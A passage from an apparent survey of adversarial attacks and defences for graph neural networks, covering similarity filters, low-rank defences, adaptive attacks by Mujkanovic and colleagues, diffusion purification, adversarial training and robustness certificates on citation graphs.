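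The penalty helps the attacker mainly when the defender filters links by similarity. As $\lambda$ increased, the attacks did slightly less damage to an undefended GCN. Stronger defences also limited the penalty's benefit. When Chen and colleagues combined several techniques, including training on attacked graphs, the best classifier still reached 79.5% accuracy on Cora and 63.6% on ogbn-arxiv under TDGIA with the penalty. Averaged over all the classifiers they tested, the penalty lowered accuracy under TDGIA by only 1.6 percentage points on Cora and 0.2 on ogbn-arxiv.

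Later evidence suggests that the loss of homophily comes from the optimised content, not from adding nodes alone. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) applied the same measure to an attack on graphs of social-media users, in which the attacker could not invent content and could only add real users from other graphs. Homophily hardly changed and never fell below the lowest value in the training graphs, so a simple threshold would not have caught the attack. The citation equivalent would be a fake paper with the text of a real one.

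Newer methods have tried to choose links and content together. TDGIA fixes the links of each batch before it optimises the content, while Chen and colleagues proposed versions that alternate between the two. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) still identifies poor coordination as a weakness of many methods, which commonly generate a fake node's content before its links. In its proposed attack, every fake node must link to the target, and a learned policy chooses further links if the budget allows. The paper describes injection as stealthier than modification because the original graph stays intact. Chen and colleagues' results show that injection is stealthier only if the defender does not compare the new papers with their neighbours, or if the attacker has prepared for that comparison.

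## Defences that clean the graph, from 2019, and the tests they failed

Nettack and Metattack mostly add links, and most of the added links join papers from different fields, which tend to have few words in common. If genuine citations rarely look like this, a defender can search for such links and delete them or give them less weight. Researchers have published many such defences since 2019. They usually reported large gains, but nearly always against attackers who did not know about the defence.

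### The Jaccard filter

In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined the changes that existing attacks made. In one example, Nettack attacked a Cora paper that had three links. It removed a link to a paper that shared some of the target's words and added links to two papers that shared none.

Wu and colleagues then trained a GCN that learned a separate weight for each link. Nettack had caused an ordinary GCN to mislabel one paper with 99.8% confidence, but the new GCN labelled it correctly with 91.2% confidence. The new GCN had learned low weights for most links between papers with no shared words. The team reasoned that deleting such links before training would be simpler.

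They measured shared vocabulary with the Jaccard similarity

$$J_{uv}=\frac{M_{11}}{M_{11}+M_{10}+M_{01}}$$

where $M_{11}$ is the number of words that occur in both papers, $M_{10}$ the number that occur only in paper $u$, and $M_{01}$ the number that occur only in paper $v$. Suppose one paper contains "graph", "neural", "network" and "training", and another contains "graph", "network" and "protein". They share two of five different words, so their similarity is 0.4. A paper that contains only "insulin" and "diet" has a similarity of 0 to the first paper, and the filter would delete a link between them.

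Wu and colleagues deleted only the links with a similarity of exactly 0. Without an attack, this hardly changed the GCN's accuracy, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora and from 69.5% to 69.6% on CiteSeer. They then attacked 40 papers in each graph and retrained the GCN. After Nettack, an unprotected GCN labelled 2.5% of the targets correctly on each graph. With the filter, it labelled 60% correctly on Cora and 77.5% on CiteSeer. The filter also worked against three other attacks, and they described it as independent of the attack.

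However, none of the four attacks was designed to get past the filter. An attacker who knew about it could choose papers from the wrong field that share at least one word with the target. For example, a paper containing "training", "muscle" and "diet" shares one of six words with the first paper above, so its similarity is about 0.17 and the link survives. Raising the threshold to remove such links would also delete genuine ones. The genuine link that Nettack removed in the Cora example had a similarity of only 0.11.

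### Keeping the main components

A second defence ignores the papers' words and looks at the pattern of links. Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, used singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into a sum of simple components. The defender keeps only the $r$ largest:

$$A_r=\sum_{k=1}^{r}\sigma_k\,u_kv_k^{T}$$

The singular value $\sigma_k$ is the size of component $k$, and $u_k$ and $v_k$ each contain one number per paper. Large components describe patterns that many papers share, such as a group of papers that cite one another. A few unusual links around a single paper fit none of these patterns, so they mostly affect the small components.

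Entezari and colleagues supported this with a short calculation. Nettack makes $d+2$ changes to a target with $d$ links, and the matrix of these changes has a largest singular value of $\sqrt{d+2}$, which is 2 for a paper with two links. If every component the defender keeps has a larger singular value than this, the attack should be discarded with the other components. They estimated that if the defender keeps ten components, fewer than 0.2% of the papers in CiteSeer and Cora-ML would have too many links for this to work. The calculation assumes that the attack forms components of its own. If the added links resemble one of the graph's main patterns, the defender keeps them.

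The team applied the same procedure to the content vectors and retrained the GCN. They also designed LowBlow, an attack on their own defence. LowBlow replaces the largest components of Nettack's changes with those of the clean graph, so that the defender will not discard the changes. The table shows the share of target papers that the GCN labelled correctly.

| Graph | GCN, no attack | GCN, Nettack | SVD, no attack | SVD, Nettack | SVD, LowBlow |
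|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 83% | 2% | 80% | 64% | 31% |
| Cora-ML | 82% | 1% | 76% | 59% | 35% |

LowBlow roughly halved the benefit of the defence, but Entezari and colleagues did not consider it a serious threat. LowBlow changed the degrees of the most heavily linked papers enough to fail the strict test that Nettack has to pass. When Entezari and colleagues allowed only links that would pass the test, the changes moved back into the small components. They concluded that the defence would work against any attack that is hard to notice. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out a different weakness of LowBlow. It produces fractional links between many papers instead of adding and removing whole links.

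### GNNGuard

Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, returned to similarity but moved the check inside the classifier. Before each layer, GNNGuard compares a paper's current representation with those of its neighbours. If $s_{uv}$ is the cosine similarity of papers $u$ and $v$, the neighbour $v$ receives the weight

$$\alpha_{uv}=\frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_w s_{uw}}\cdot\frac{n_u}{n_u+1}$$

where the sum runs over $u$'s neighbours and $n_u$ is the number of them with a similarity other than zero. The paper's own representation has weight $1/(n_u+1)$.

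Suppose a paper has three neighbours, whose similarities to it are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05. A plain average would give the paper and each neighbour a weight of 0.25. GNNGuard keeps the paper's own weight at 0.25 but gives the neighbours 0.47, 0.24 and 0.04. It can also cut the last link, and Zhang and Zitnik's released code cuts any link with a similarity below 0.1. GNNGuard mixes each layer's weights with those from the layer before to prevent the graph from changing abruptly between layers.

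Zhang and Zitnik designed GNNGuard to defend against poisoning attacks and report that it outperformed existing defences by 15.3% on average. They did not test it against attacks adapted to it. Like the Jaccard filter, it has an obvious weakness, because an attacker can add links to papers from the wrong field whose content resembles the target's.

### Pro-GNN

*Pro-GNN* combines several of these ideas. Its inventors, in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020), assumed that a clean graph has few links, a small number of main components, and links that mostly join similar papers. Pro-GNN treats the graph as something to learn along with the classifier. It replaces $A$ with a matrix $S$ of link strengths and looks for

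$$\min_{S,\theta}\;\mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(S,X),y\big)+\beta_1\lVert S-A\rVert_F^2+\frac{\beta_2}{2}\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\left\lVert\frac{X_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\rVert^2+\beta_3\lVert S\rVert_*+\beta_4\lVert S\rVert_1$$

The first term is the usual training loss. The second keeps $S$ close to the graph the defender received, and the third penalises strong links between papers with different content. $\lVert S\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values and $\lVert S\rVert_1$ is the sum of the link strengths, so the last two terms favour a graph with few nonzero singular values and few links. The four $\beta$ values set the weight of each penalty.

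Pro-GNN alternates between training the classifier and updating the graph. Each update subtracts a fixed amount from every singular value of the graph's adjacency matrix and replaces negative results with zero. If the amount is 0.5, a singular value of 6 becomes 5.5 and one of 0.4 becomes zero. The update then does the same to the individual link strengths. The original tests again used attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

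### Soft Median

A defender can also change how the classifier combines neighbours, instead of looking for bad links. A single extreme value can move a plain average as far as the attacker likes, whereas a median stays within the range of the true values until about half of the values are false. Geisler and colleagues introduced a smooth version of the median, the Soft Median, in the same 2021 paper as PR-BCD.

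For each paper, the classifier first computes the median of its neighbours' representations, one number at a time. It then takes a weighted average in which neighbour $v$ has a weight proportional to

$$A_{uv}\,e^{-c_v/\tau}$$

where $c_v$ is the distance from $v$'s representation to the median and $\tau$ is a setting. With a very large $\tau$ this is the ordinary average, and with a very small one only the neighbours closest to the median count.

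In the toy calculation from the previous sections, a target and its two neighbours each score +1, and one fake paper scoring −5 brings the plain average down to −0.5. The median of the four scores is +1, so the fake paper is 6 away from it. With $\tau=2$, the Soft Median gives the fake paper only 5% of the weight of each other paper. The result is +0.90, so the Soft Median stops a single fake paper with extreme content.

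Four ordinary wrong-field papers, however, outnumber the three correct ones, so the median moves to −1 and the correct papers become the outliers. The result is −0.57, compared with −0.14 for the plain average. An attacker who avoids extreme values needs as many links as before.

The full defence also spreads each link's influence over nearby papers and keeps only each paper's 64 strongest connections. Unlike most researchers who propose defences, Geisler and colleagues applied gradient attacks directly to their own defended model.

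### Seven defences against attackers who knew them

Image-classifier researchers had already learned that weak tests can make a defence look strong. In 2018, one team broke seven of nine published image defences by designing attacks for each. Mujkanovic and colleagues checked whether graph defences had the same problem. They surveyed 49 published defences, sorted them by approach and selected seven, usually the most cited of their type. They made the selection before running any experiments, so the results could not have influenced it.

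The seven included the five defences above. The sixth, RGCN, represents each paper by a range of values instead of a single value and gives less weight to the most uncertain values. The seventh, GRAND, randomly blanks out the content of some papers during training and penalises the classifier if its predictions change.

Mujkanovic and colleagues gave the attacker complete knowledge of the data, the classifier and the defence. Gradient attacks often fail against a defended model for technical reasons, such as when a filter blocks the gradient for every link it would delete. They therefore replaced or switched off the parts that caused these failures while searching for an attack, then restored the full defence to measure accuracy.

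| Defence | Did its inventors test an adaptive attack? | How Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard filter | No | Considered only links that the filter would keep |
| SVD | Yes (LowBlow) | Replaced the decomposition with a simpler formula and favoured links that survive it |
| GNNGuard | No | Kept the similarity threshold from blocking gradients |
| Pro-GNN | No | Designed the changes on several copies with different random starting weights |
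| Soft Median | Yes | Measured distances to all papers, so that missing links also had a gradient |
| RGCN | No | Used gradients directly, after changing one constant to avoid numerical errors |
| GRAND | No | Fixed the random choices during the search and started from a successful attack on Pro-GNN |

A first working attack took about half an hour for the Jaccard filter and three days for SVD. Pro-GNN required the most improvisation. Changes designed on one copy of Pro-GNN did little damage to another copy with different random starting weights, a result that could easily have been mistaken for robustness.

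The tests used versions of Cora and CiteSeer with 2,485 and 2,110 papers, each split at random five times, and covered both evasion and poisoning. In attacks on the whole test set, the attacker could change up to 15% of all links. Attacks on single papers used 120 targets per split, each with one to 25 links, and the attacker could make up to twice as many changes as the target had links. At each budget, the team counted only the most damaging attack it had found.

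For comparison, the team also designed attacks on an ordinary GCN and tested the defended models on the altered graphs, as most inventors of defences had done. It tuned the settings of the defences and of the undefended GCN to make them as robust as possible without losing accuracy on the clean graph. For GNNGuard, and for the Soft Median on Cora, it found no settings much better than the original ones.

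### The results

Accuracy at a single budget can be misleading, so Mujkanovic and colleagues summarised each whole-graph test with the area between two lines. The upper line is the classifier's accuracy as the budget grows, and the lower one is the accuracy of a network that uses only the text:

$$\text{RAUC}\propto\int_0^{b_0}\big(\text{acc}(b)-\text{acc}_{\text{text}}\big)\,db$$

The integral stops at the budget $b_0$ where the two lines meet, because beyond it a user would get better accuracy by ignoring the links. The team scaled the result so that 0% means no better than text alone and 100% means no errors. For single targets, the team used the area under the whole accuracy curve.

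By these measures, adaptive attacks reduced robustness by 40% on average compared with the standard ones, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN in the whole-graph tests, and most of the others were about as robust. GRAND and the Soft Median kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than originally reported. GRAND did well on CiteSeer but less well on Cora, so a defence that helps on one citation graph may not help on another.

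SVD did worst by far. An attacker who changed 2% of the links in Cora, or about 100, reduced SVD's accuracy to below 24%. In one whole-graph test, where the attacker could change at most 5% of the links, accuracy fell to 9%, which is worse than picking one of the seven labels at random. The 5% attack by Xu and colleagues had left an undefended GCN with 72% accuracy, though in a different setup.

To find links that SVD would keep, Mujkanovic and colleagues gave each paper $i$ a score $P_{ii}$ between 0 and 1, which measures how much of a change to that paper's links survives the decomposition. They then estimated the effect of changing a link as

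$$(A+\delta A)_r\approx A_r+\delta A\circ W,\qquad W_{ij}=\frac{P_{ii}+P_{jj}}{2}$$

where $\delta A$ contains the changes and $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. A new link between papers with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 keeps about 80% of its strength, while one between papers with scores of 0.04 and 0.02 keeps about 3%. Nettack wasted much of its budget on links of the second kind, and this is why SVD had looked so strong against it.

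The papers with high scores tend to have many links, and the successful attacks connected these papers to one another. The added links probably do so much damage because the decomposition describes the entire graph with a few components, in which heavily linked papers dominate. Changing the links between those papers can then affect papers everywhere. The SVD defence stopped one kind of attack but allowed a worse one.

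The other successful attacks also avoided leaving the trace that each defence was designed to detect. Attacks on GNNGuard connected papers with very similar content. Attacks on the Jaccard filter avoided pairs with no shared words, yet joined papers from different fields just as often as attacks on an undefended GCN. Sharing a word is therefore a poor sign that two papers belong to the same field. Against GNNGuard, GRAND and the Soft Median, attackers also deleted more links than usual, and a filter cannot restore genuine links that have been deleted.

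The premise of SVD was also doubtful. Some effective attacks on the ordinary GCN changed the large components of the graph, so the defence would not always have caught even an attacker who knew nothing about it.

These results are still upper limits on robustness, since a better attack might lower accuracy further. Mujkanovic and colleagues think the estimate for the GCN is probably more accurate than those for the defences, because many researchers have spent years attacking it. If so, the comparison overstates how robust the defences are relative to the GCN.

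A real attacker would seldom know as much as the one in these tests, and a defence that stops only uninformed attackers may still be useful. But the inventors of most defences had claimed general robustness, which standard tests cannot establish. The tests were also limited by their small graphs, so the team did one run on the larger ogbn-arxiv, using a version of the Jaccard filter based on cosine similarity. The filter helped against a standard attack, but the classifier did slightly worse than a GCN with no filter under an adaptive attack.

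### A reusable set of altered graphs

Designing a new attack for every defence takes time, so Mujkanovic and colleagues released the altered graphs from their experiments. Anyone proposing a new defence can test it on these graphs. If its accuracy on any of them falls to the level of an undefended GCN, the defence is not robust in the worst case, and no further testing is needed. The graphs designed to defeat Pro-GNN are especially useful because they also considerably reduced the accuracy of other models.

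A defence that passes the test has only survived attacks designed for other models. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the attack designed for a particular model did more damage to it than any attack borrowed from another. If SVD were a new defence and the collection left out the graphs made for it, SVD would pass part of the test, even though an attack designed for it brings its accuracy close to zero. Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

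### Later low-rank and similarity methods

Some later work made the older defences faster without changing what they look for. SVD and Pro-GNN turn a sparse graph into a matrix with a number for every pair of papers, or 28.7 billion entries for ogbn-arxiv. *GARNET* (2022) instead builds a sparse graph from the main components. It is also meant to work on graphs where linked nodes differ, which earlier defences handled badly. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (Alchihabi and En, 2023) starts from an SVD estimate of the graph, then refines it together with the classifier and prunes the weak links.

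Both methods assume that attacks mostly affect the small components. Testing their robustness would therefore require an attack that targets the components they keep. Good results against Nettack or Metattack would not be enough, because SVD also did well against Nettack.

Similarity filters may also have succeeded partly because of the graphs they were tested on. *EdgePruner* (2023) compared genuine links with those added by a poisoning attack on models that learn without labels. On Cora, CiteSeer and two networks of scientific co-authors, the added links mostly joined papers or authors with low similarity. On two graphs of products that Amazon customers buy together, the added links varied much more in similarity, so a filter would have had more trouble separating them from genuine ones. The attack did not try to evade a filter, which made its links easier to detect. With the homophily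 penalty that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, fake papers are hard to filter even on citation graphs.

### Diffusion-based purification

All these defences depend on a guess about how attacked graphs differ from clean ones. In *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (2025), Luo, Sun and colleagues tried to learn the difference from data. Their method, DiffSP, uses a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, which learns to remove random noise that has been added to clean examples. DiffSP adds noise to an attacked graph, which should mask the attacker's changes, and then removes the noise step by step to produce something like a clean graph.

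DiffSP adds noise to a graph by switching links on and off at random. After $t$ steps, each pair of papers keeps its original state with probability $\bar\alpha^{(t)}$. Otherwise, DiffSP redraws the pair's state, with the probability of a link equal to the share of all pairs that are linked in the graph. In Cora, that share is about 0.14%. If $\bar\alpha^{(t)}$ is 0.6, an existing link has just over a 60% chance of remaining, and an unlinked pair has about a 0.06% chance of gaining a link.

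Equal noise everywhere would also destroy genuine links, so DiffSP adds more of it around suspicious papers. It finds them by looking at the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ from a paper to its $k$ nearest papers in the classifier's last hidden layer:

$$\Gamma=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

$\Gamma$ is 1.4 if the three nearest papers are at distances of 1, 2 and 4, and 7.1 if they are at 3, 3.5 and 4. A high value means that none of the paper's neighbours is much closer than the others, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that an attack has moved the paper away from where it belongs. The noise for a link depends on the product of the $\Gamma$ values of the two papers it connects.

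A second addition keeps the cleaned graph close to the original, because a diffusion model can produce many other plausible graphs. DiffSP steers each step towards the attacked graph, which differs from the original in only a small share of its links. When Luo and colleagues made the steering too strong, accuracy fell, and they think the attacker's changes had returned.

The table shows average accuracy under three attacks on the whole graph, which changed 10%, 20% and 30% of the links. The strongest used gradients, while the other two chose links largely or entirely at random.

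| Defence | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | 66.6% | 55.2% |
| SVD | 62.3% | 49.2% |
| GNNGuard | 66.9% | 59.5% |
| Jaccard filter | 70.0% | 61.3% |
| GARNET | 70.1% | 57.0% |
| Soft Median | 75.1% | 59.8% |
| DiffSP | 76.2% | 64.6% |

DiffSP came first on both graphs, though it beat the Soft Median by only about one point on Cora. SVD did worse than no defence, even though these attacks were not designed to defeat it. DiffSP's lead was larger under three other attacks, including Nettack and PR-BCD, where it averaged 76.6% on Cora, compared with 70.5% for GNNGuard and 57.1% for the undefended GCN.

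Luo and colleagues used existing attacks without adapting them to DiffSP, so these figures are comparable to the early results for SVD and GNNGuard, not to those from the adaptive tests. The random noise and several rounds of cleaning would make an adaptive attack harder to design. But GRAND also relied on randomness, and fixing the random choices during the search was enough to get around it. An attacker might also look for changes that keep $\Gamma$ low.

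DiffSP must train on a clean graph, so it can defend only against evasion attacks. In the tests on citation graphs, the test papers were present during training, so the diffusion model may have learned some of the genuine links it later had to restore, much as defenders in KDD Cup 2020 could memorise the real papers. The method also considers every pair of papers at every step, and Luo and colleagues list its running time as something to improve.

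### Language models as link filters

A Jaccard filter compares words without knowing what they mean. It gives a similarity of 0 to a paper on "heart attacks" and one on "myocardial infarction", although they have the same subject, and it keeps a link between two unrelated papers that both contain "training". A language model that reads both titles and abstracts could avoid both mistakes. In 2024, Zhang, Wang and colleagues took up the broader question in a paper entitled *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*

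This approach requires a text-attributed graph, such as ogbn-arxiv, because the model needs readable text such as abstracts, not bags of words. It would also take a lot of computation on a large graph. Checking every link in ogbn-arxiv once would require more than a million judgements, unless a less computationally demanding filter first picked out the suspicious links.

A filter that uses a language model compares papers better than the Jaccard filter does, but it still looks for links between papers that do not seem to belong together. An attacker who knows about the filter and has access to the same language model, or a similar one, can discard the links it rejects and search among those it accepts. Many of these connect neighbouring fields. A citation from a machine-learning paper to a statistics paper, for example, is plausible but may still push the classifier towards the wrong label.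 Testing the filter with an ordinary attack, which is not designed to evade it, would therefore reveal little about how well it holds up.

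## Adversarial training and provable guarantees, from 2019

A filter protects a classifier only while attacks leave traces it can detect, but adversarial training does not depend on such traces. The defender attacks the classifier throughout training so that it learns to label papers correctly on altered graphs. The classifier may still fail against an attack the defender did not try, so other researchers have worked on certificates, which prove that no attack within a stated budget can change the classifier's prediction.

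### Training on attacked graphs

Xu and colleagues trained a GCN this way in 2019, using their own PGD attack. The defender looks for

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{A'\in\mathcal B(A)}\;\sum_{i\in V_L}\ell\big(f_\theta(A',X)_i,\,y_i\big)$$

where $V_L$ is the set of labelled papers, $\ell$ is the loss on one paper, and $\mathcal B(A)$ contains every graph that the attacker can make from $A$ within the budget. The inner maximum finds the worst graph for the current weights. The outer minimum finds the weights whose worst graph does the least harm. Solving both exactly is impractical, so Xu and colleagues alternated between 20 steps of PGD and one update of the weights. They repeated this 1,000 times, whereas ordinary training took 200 rounds.

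The table shows the GCN's error rate on Cora when PGD changed different shares of the links.

| Links changed during training | No attack | 5% attack | 10% attack | 20% attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| 5% | 18.2% | 22.0% | 32.1% | 40.1% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 23.9% | 26.4% | 36.3% |
| 20% | 21.3% | 26.5% | 31.0% | 33.5% |

Training on 5% attacks helped against 5% attacks but hardly at all against larger ones. Training on larger attacks gave wider protection but raised the error rate on the clean graph, by 3.2 percentage points at the 20% level. Xu and colleagues recommended 10% as a compromise.

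### Why the early tests misled

Xu and colleagues attacked the classifier after training it on a graph that already contained the test papers. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) proved in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that a classifier can be perfectly robust in such a test without learning anything useful, just by storing the clean graph and using it in place of the altered one. Defenders in KDD Cup 2020 had a similar advantage.

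Earlier work on adversarial training also used self-training, in which an ordinary classifier predicts the missing labels and a second one trains on these predictions. The predictions come from the clean graph and cover the test papers, so the second classifier can memorise their predicted labels. When Gosch and colleagues tested the two techniques separately on Cora, most of the robustness came from self-training. Adversarial training alone sometimes made the classifier less robust.

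Gosch and colleagues then demonstrated an extreme case of the flaw by training a more flexible classifier, GPRGNN, with self-training and attacks that changed up to 100% of the links. It labelled 82.0% of Cora's test papers correctly without an attack, and 81.7% after PGD had made as many changes as the graph had links. GPRGNN had learned to ignore the links and match each paper's text to its predicted label. To prevent this, they left the test papers out of training in their main experiments.

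### Learned propagation

A GCN combines neighbours by a fixed rule, so training on attacked graphs cannot change how far it relies on them. GPRGNN first computes scores for each paper from its text alone. With these scores in a matrix $H$, the prediction is

$$Z=\text{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{10}\gamma_k\,\hat A^kH\right)$$

During training, the classifier learns a weight $\gamma_k$ for information that has travelled $k$ steps through the graph. If attacks make direct neighbours unreliable, $\gamma_1$ can shrink.

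The training attacks were limited only in their total number of changes, so they could replace most of a paper's links. GPRGNN then learned weights close to zero for odd numbers of steps and relied mainly on $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$. Information can travel to a neighbour and back in two steps, so both terms contain much of the paper's own content, and the classifier became robust partly by making little use of other papers.

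Gosch and colleagues therefore designed LR-BCD, a version of PR-BCD that limits the changes at each paper to half its number of links, rounded down. GPRGNN relied more on the links when it trained against this attack. But the limit also stops the attacker from changing any links at a paper that has only one, although poorly connected papers had been the easiest targets.

The table shows accuracy on Cora-ML before and after a PR-BCD attack with no limit on link changes per paper. The attacker knew each classifier and had a budget of 25% of the test papers' links, counted as half the sum of their degrees. The adversarially trained classifiers used self-training and learned from PR-BCD attacks with a 20% budget.

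| Classifier | No attack | PR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.5% | 38.0% |
| GCN, adversarial training | 83.0% | 44.7% |
| Soft Median | 81.7% | 55.4% |
| GPRGNN | 83.4% | 46.6% |
| GPRGNN, self-training only | 84.6% | 54.9% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 82.5% | 69.0% |

Nearly all of the GCN's improvement came from self-training, which on its own raised accuracy under attack to 44.3%. Adding adversarial training to self-training raised the GCN's accuracy by less than half a point, but GPRGNN's by 14 points. It lowered GPRGNN's accuracy on the clean graph by about two points, not much more than the variation between data splits.

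The results on ogbn-arxiv were much weaker. Training against LR-BCD lowered GPRGNN's clean accuracy from 71.9% to 70.9%. It raised accuracy under a 5% LR-BCD attack only from 54.6% to 55.9%, and lowered accuracy under PR-BCD from 54.0% to 53.4%. The same training had a larger effect on APPNP, which has the same structure as GPRGNN but fixed weights, raising its accuracy under the 5% LR-BCD attack from 52.4% to 56.5% and lowering its clean accuracy from 70.6% to 68.2%. A network that uses only the text reaches 55.5% on this graph, so under the LR-BCD attack citations added at most one percentage point to the accuracy of the adversarially trained classifiers.

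These attacks used knowledge of the defended model, so the results are stronger evidence than the early results for graph filters. The results are still only upper limits on robustness, and EvA later found more damaging changes than PR-BCD on several citation graphs.

Some later training methods leave the graph unchanged. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies adversarial changes to the hidden representations in every layer. These changes need not match any edit an attacker could make to a paper's words or links.

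### Certificates for changed words

The first certificate for graph neural networks came from the inventors of Metattack, Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*. It covers changes to the words in papers but not to the links. The attacker may switch on or off a limited number of words in each paper and in total, after training. For a paper with label $y^*$, the worst-case margin over another label $y$ is

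$$m(y^*,y)=\min_{X'}\big[f_\theta(X')_{y^*}-f_\theta(X')_y\big]$$

where $X'$ ranges over all the permitted changes and $f_\theta$ gives the paper's scores. If this margin is positive for every other label, no permitted change can flip the prediction.

Finding the exact minimum is too hard, partly because ReLU puts a bend in the function. Zügner and Günnemann calculate a lower limit $R$ and an upper limit $S$ for the input to each ReLU under any permitted change. If both limits have the same sign, the input never crosses the bend. If $R$ is negative and $S$ positive, they replace the single output $\max(x,0)$ with every $h$ that satisfies

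$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge x,\qquad h\le\frac{S(x-R)}{S-R}$$

Suppose the input lies between −1 and 3. For an input of 1, the real output is 1, but the relaxed problem allows anything from 1 to 1.5. An attacker in the relaxed problem can therefore do everything a real attacker can, plus some things a real one can't. If the worst margin in the relaxed problem is still positive, say 0.2, the real worst margin is at least 0.2 and the label is safe.

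A negative result is less conclusive, because the imaginary attacker may have succeeded only by doing something impossible. Zügner and Günnemann then try the corresponding word changes on the real network. A flipped label proves that the paper is vulnerable; otherwise, its status remains unknown.

The relaxed problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. In its "dual" version, every permitted solution gives a valid lower limit on the margin, so a quick approximate solution is enough for a proof, and the method is fast enough to use during training. Zügner and Günnemann added a penalty for labelled papers whose guaranteed margin was below $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence in the correct label. They set a smaller target for unlabelled papers to avoid making the classifier too confident in predictions that might be wrong.

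In the tests, the attacker could change up to 1% of the vocabulary in any one paper, or 28 words on Cora-ML. Few papers had a certificate after ordinary training, but the new training raised the number as much as fourfold with little loss of accuracy. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) extends this work with another kind of relaxation and also derives guarantees for the whole graph.

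### Certificates for changed links

Links are harder to handle because one change can affect the predictions for many papers. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, developed the first certificate for added and removed links, but for a different classifier from the GCN. It computes scores from each paper's text, then takes a weighted average over the whole graph. The weights for paper $v$ form the vector

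$$\pi_v=(1-\alpha)\,\big[(I-\alpha D^{-1}A)^{-1}\big]_{v,:}$$

where $D$ contains the numbers of outgoing links. These weights are a form of PageRank, a measure first used to rank web pages. Imagine a reader who starts at $v$, follows a random link with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise jumps back to $v$. Each weight is the share of time that the reader spends at a particular paper.

The margin between two labels is then a weighted sum of score differences, and the attacker tries to steer the reader towards papers that favour the wrong label. If the only limit is on the number of changes at each paper, an algorithm can solve this problem exactly. It picks the most useful changes at every paper, recalculates every paper's value, and repeats until its choices stop changing. Each paper then has either a certificate or a known successful attack.

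Adding a limit on the total number of changes makes the exact problem intractable. Bojchevski and Günnemann relax it to a linear program, so a negative result is again inconclusive.

In the experiments on Cora-ML and CiteSeer, more papers had a certificate when the attacker could only remove links than when it could also add them. Papers surrounded mostly by others with the same label were safer. Reducing $\alpha$, which gives more weight to the paper itself, increased the number of certificates and lowered accuracy by at most 0.5%. The guarantees do not cover every possible rewiring, because the attacker was not allowed to change a set of links that kept the graph connected.

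### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of the graph, runs the classifier on each and takes the most common label as the prediction. The certificate applies to this combined prediction rather than to the classifier's output on a single copy.

Suppose the defender deletes every link independently with probability 0.9. If an attacker adds three links, all three vanish in $0.9^3$, or 72.9%, of the copies on average. These copies follow the same distribution as random copies of the clean graph. If a label would win a share $p$ of the votes on the clean graph, its share after the attack is

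$$0.729\,p+0.271\,q\;\ge\;0.729\,p$$

where $q$ is its share in the copies where at least one added link survives. The attacker can at worst reduce $q$ to zero. The label therefore keeps its majority if $0.729\,p$ is greater than 0.5, which means that $p$ must exceed about 0.686. This holds for any three links, however cleverly the attacker chooses them.

Guarantees are easier to obtain against removed links. If the attacker removes three genuine links, the attacked copies match the 72.9% of clean copies in which random deletion had already removed those links. The remaining clean copies can supply at most 27.1 percentage points of a class's vote, so a clean vote share above 63.6% guarantees a majority after the attack.

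The defender has to estimate $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee is statistical. If 7,000 of 10,000 copies vote for the label, the defender can be 95% confident that $p$ is at least about 0.69, which is just enough to certify the label against three added links. With 700 votes out of 1,000, the lower limit would be about 0.67, which is too low to certify it.

The method's drawback is that it deletes genuine links at the same rate as false ones. A paper with four links loses all of them in about 66% of the copies, leaving the classifier with only the paper's text. Even a unanimous vote guarantees the label against at most six added links, since the chance of deleting all of seven added links, $0.9^7$, is below 0.5. Deleting 99% of links instead of 90% would raise the maximum to 68, but a paper with four links would then keep any of them in only about 4% of the copies.

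Gosch and colleagues used a more general version, published in 2020, that also adds random links. They deleted links with probability 0.6 and joined unlinked papers with probability 0.01. In a version of Cora with 2,485 papers, this gives each paper about 25 random links on average and leaves fewer than two genuine ones.

The table shows certified accuracy on Cora, the share of test papers whose label is correct and guaranteed. The guarantees used 100,000 copies. The middle columns show certified accuracy when any one or any four links are added anywhere in the graph.

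| Classifier | No attack | 1 added link | 4 added links | 7 removed links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 30.9% | 19.9% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Soft Median | 66.9% | 66.1% | 63.3% | 64.6% |
| GPRGNN, trained on LR-BCD | 74.7% | 71.3% | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| GPRGNN, trained on PR-BCD | 76.4% | 75.6% | 74.5% | 74.9% |

Without smoothing, the GCN and the GPRGNN trained on PR-BCD both reached 79.9% accuracy. The random links added in smoothing sharply reduced the GCN's accuracy, while the GPRGNN lost only 3.5 points. This GPRGNN also has the best guarantees in the table, probably in part because it relies less on the links. The version trained on LR-BCD relies on them more and loses almost ten points by the fourth added link.

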